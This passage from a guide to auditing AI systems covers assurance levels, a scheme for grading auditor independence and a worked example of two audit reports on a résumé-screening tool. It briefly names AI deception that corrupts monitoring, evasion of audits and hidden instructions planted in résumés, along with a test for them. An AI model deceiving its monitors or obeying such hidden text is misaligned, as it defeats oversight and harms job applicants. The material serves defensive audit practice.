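The wording therefore shows which level the auditor gave. A negative conclusion depends heavily on how thoroughly the auditor looked, so the list of procedures matters more in that case. The standard sets no percentage for either level. It also excludes consulting and "agreed-upon procedures", in which a firm carries out a list of checks that the client has approved. These services may be useful, but they are not assurance in the accountants' sense.

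An auditor can give a high level of assurance about an unimportant statement, such as that a fairness policy exists. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) argues that this happened with the EU's audits of online platforms. The rules required reasonable assurance, but most of the requirements concerned procedures. Few criteria covered how the algorithms should behave, and each audit firm had to write its own. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells audits and lobbied for the accounting standard, so it has an interest in praising the standard. Brown's account of the EU audits still seems right, and Brown concedes that accountants have not settled how many test runs are enough when a system's outputs vary.

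### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a longer scale for auditing the developers of the most capable AI systems. Each level adds to the access and checks of the one before.

| Level | Time and access | Main checks | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions, some internal information | The auditor's own tests, some attempted attacks, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
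| AAL-2, moderate | Months; part of the model's internals, logs, decision records, staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; confirming that the tested model is the one in use | Faults in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and relevant staff | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
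| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; records that reveal tampering, hardware, facilities | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, hardware tests | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes but will probably not find fraud. The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. The later readiness dates depend on companies and funders starting to invest soon.

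Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first audits to reach it. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR. Fortune (2026) describes AAL-1 as similar to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. That is a little generous, because the paper reports that most evaluators had only ordinary user access, whereas AAL-1 includes several versions of a model and the ability to turn off some safety filters. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 to be the minimum for developers of advanced AI, and AAL-2 the near-term goal for the leading ones.

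Practice has changed since January. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR says the companies gave it more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. Some assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have the months of time that AAL-2 requires. Whether their work reaches AAL-2 also depends on what they check and whether the company lets them speak freely to staff in several departments.

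Auditing against the scale is too expensive for most résumé tools. But an employer whose supplier advertises an "AAL-2 audit" can ask whether the auditor repeated any of the supplier's tests and confirmed which version of the tool customers use. If the auditor did not do both, the audit did not reach that level.

### Grading the auditor's independence

The protocol that Ghanem and Al-Bander published in September 2026 grades the independence of an audit's people, technical base and evidence, each from 0 to 3. The evidence grade, described earlier, depends on who could have altered the records. The other two scales are as follows.

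| Grade | People | Technical base, if the auditor uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and safety filters as the audited system |
| 1 | Another team with the same managers | Different version of the model, but shared tools, filters or hosting |
| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee pays | Different model family, supplier and tools |
| 3 | An outsider whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, or a fixed check that anyone can repeat |

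An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints an auditor that uses the same model as the audited system and relies on that system's account of its own actions, the audit scores 3, 0 and 0, so its overall grade is 0. A company that won't disclose which model and tools it uses can score no higher than 1 for technical base. A named person must sign the opinion, and if anyone has measured the auditor's detection rate, the report gives both that rate and the false alarm rate.

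Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate why this matters with a mathematical model in which a company's internal team uses a second AI agent from the same model family as the first and relies on the provider's logs. In the categories of fault that leave a trace in those logs, the team finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed. In the other categories, it finds none. The 5.9% depends on assumed values and ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander say it does not predict the performance of any real audit. The model also leaves out false alarms and faults that the human auditors would find themselves.

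Two audits can get the same single grade but differ widely in the faults they catch. In the same model, an in-house team with a different AI model and tamper-proof records catches at least 51.6% of every type of fault, while a regulator's auditor who relies on the provider's logs misses some types entirely. Both audits get a grade of 1, so a buyer should ask for all three numbers.

The protocol is also designed for AI agents that act with little supervision. According to the protocol, software that scores applications for a human decision-maker needs only a conventional audit. The résumé tool is close to that case if recruiters really make the decisions.

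### Two reports on the résumé tool

Suppose the employer has two reports. The policy report, which the supplier commissioned, confirms that there is a fairness policy, a model card (a developer's summary of a model's purpose and test results) and a written procedure for reviewing rejections. It concludes that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The test report, which the employer commissioned, describes 1,000 matched pairs of résumés, 299 summaries with no invented qualifications, a check of the timed review logs, and one request the supplier never answered.

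| Claim | What the policy report supports | What the test report supports |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Treats men and women alike | The supplier has said it intends this | True for care jobs; unproven for engineering |
| (b) Invents qualifications in fewer than 1% of summaries | Nothing about this tool | True, with 95% confidence |
| (c) Ignores hidden instructions | Nothing | Nothing, and the report explains why |
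| (d) A recruiter reviews every rejection | The supplier gives customers a suitable procedure | False |

For claim (a), the model card may include bias tests, but they concern the language model the supplier rents, so they don't show how the tool treats applicants. In the test report, the tool forwarded only the man's copy in 15 of 1,000 pairs overall and only the woman's in 10, which is comfortably within the 2-point limit. But the limit applies to each job family. The counts were 5 and 5 in the 500 care pairs, and 10 and 5 in the 500 engineering pairs. The engineering difference is 1 point, with a 95% range from 0.5 points in the women's favour to 2.5 in the men's. The tool may well be fair to engineers, but 500 pairs are too few to show it, because the range extends past the limit. A fresh test of 3,000 engineering pairs would narrow the range to about 0.6 points either side.

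For claim (b), 299 clean summaries are just enough, provided the auditor drew them at random from the employer's own applications and had two people read each one.

The unanswered request concerned claim (c). The supplier's terms forbid attacks on the tool without its consent, so the auditor asked twice for permission to upload résumés with hidden text. Without a reply, the auditor did not run the test and gave no opinion on the claim. When an auditor cannot get enough evidence and a qualified conclusion would be inadequate, the accounting standard requires the auditor to decline to give a conclusion or withdraw. The supplier's silence might mean that it knows of a weakness, or only that the request went to someone on leave. The employer can repeat the request as a customer deciding whether to renew.

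The auditor reached a definite but unwelcome finding on claim (d). Of the 120 rejection emails with no matching entry in the review log, the auditor traced 31 to duplicates, which leaves 89 people whose applications nobody reviewed. The employer should also look into the six-second reviews.

Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme, both reports could get the same grade. Each auditor was paid by an organisation whose work it examined, because the test report covers the employer's recruiters, so each scores 2 for people. Both could score 3 for technical base if people did the reading and ordinary software did the counting. Neither scores above 1 for evidence, because the supplier could have altered its policies and the employer its logs. The employer learns far more from the test report, but the grade was never meant to measure that.

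### Signs of a box-ticking audit

Each of these signs has an innocent explanation, and one question will often settle which applies.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor examined only documents | The buyer asked for a document-only scope | Which claim was the audit meant to check? |
| The report gives no sample sizes | The auditor checked every record | How many records were there? |
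| There are no findings | The tool is sound, or the supplier fixed the faults before publication | What did the draft report list? |
| The wording matches the firm's other reports | Standard wording helps readers compare reports | Do the descriptions of events match as well? |
| The work took two days | The claim was narrow and the tests ran automatically | What did each person do? |
| The tool scored perfectly on a published test | The tool is good at the task | Could the supplier have tuned the tool to those cases? |
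| The conclusion is wider than the tests | The marketing department wrote the summary | What does the signed report conclude? |

A report that shows four of the signs may still be good for its purpose, such as checking that a new supplier has assigned responsibility for complaints. If the buyer asked for a document-only scope, the visit will probably be short and the report will probably have few findings and no sample sizes.

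The most revealing question is what result would have made the auditor fail the claim. An auditor who tested something can name one immediately, such as three invented qualifications in 299 summaries or one unreviewed rejection. If only a missing document could have led to a fail, the audit could not have detected faulty behaviour in the tool.

### Using a weak report

The easiest step for an employer with only the policy report is to ask the supplier for the raw results behind any figure in the model card: each test case, the output and the grade. The supplier may have to remove applicants' names, but that is no reason to withhold the outcomes. The employer can then recount the failures and split them by job family, which is how a reader of the test report would spot the gap in the engineering evidence.

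The employer can also rerun a small sample of the tests, which may be enough to reveal a weakness. Suppose it gets the supplier's consent, hides a list of skills in 20 résumés and compares the recommendations with those for clean copies. If three recommendations change, and the clean copies get the same result when resubmitted, the employer has found a real weakness in an afternoon. If none changes, the true rate of changed recommendations could still be as high as 14%, so the employer should not treat claim (c) as proven.

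If the supplier refuses both requests, the employer can limit what the tool does. It could use the tool only to write summaries, and have recruiters read each résumé before they see the summary. It could start with one job family, sign a short contract, and stop relying on the report whenever the supplier changes the underlying model. A mistake by the tool would then be more likely to waste a few minutes of a recruiter's time than to lose an applicant the job.
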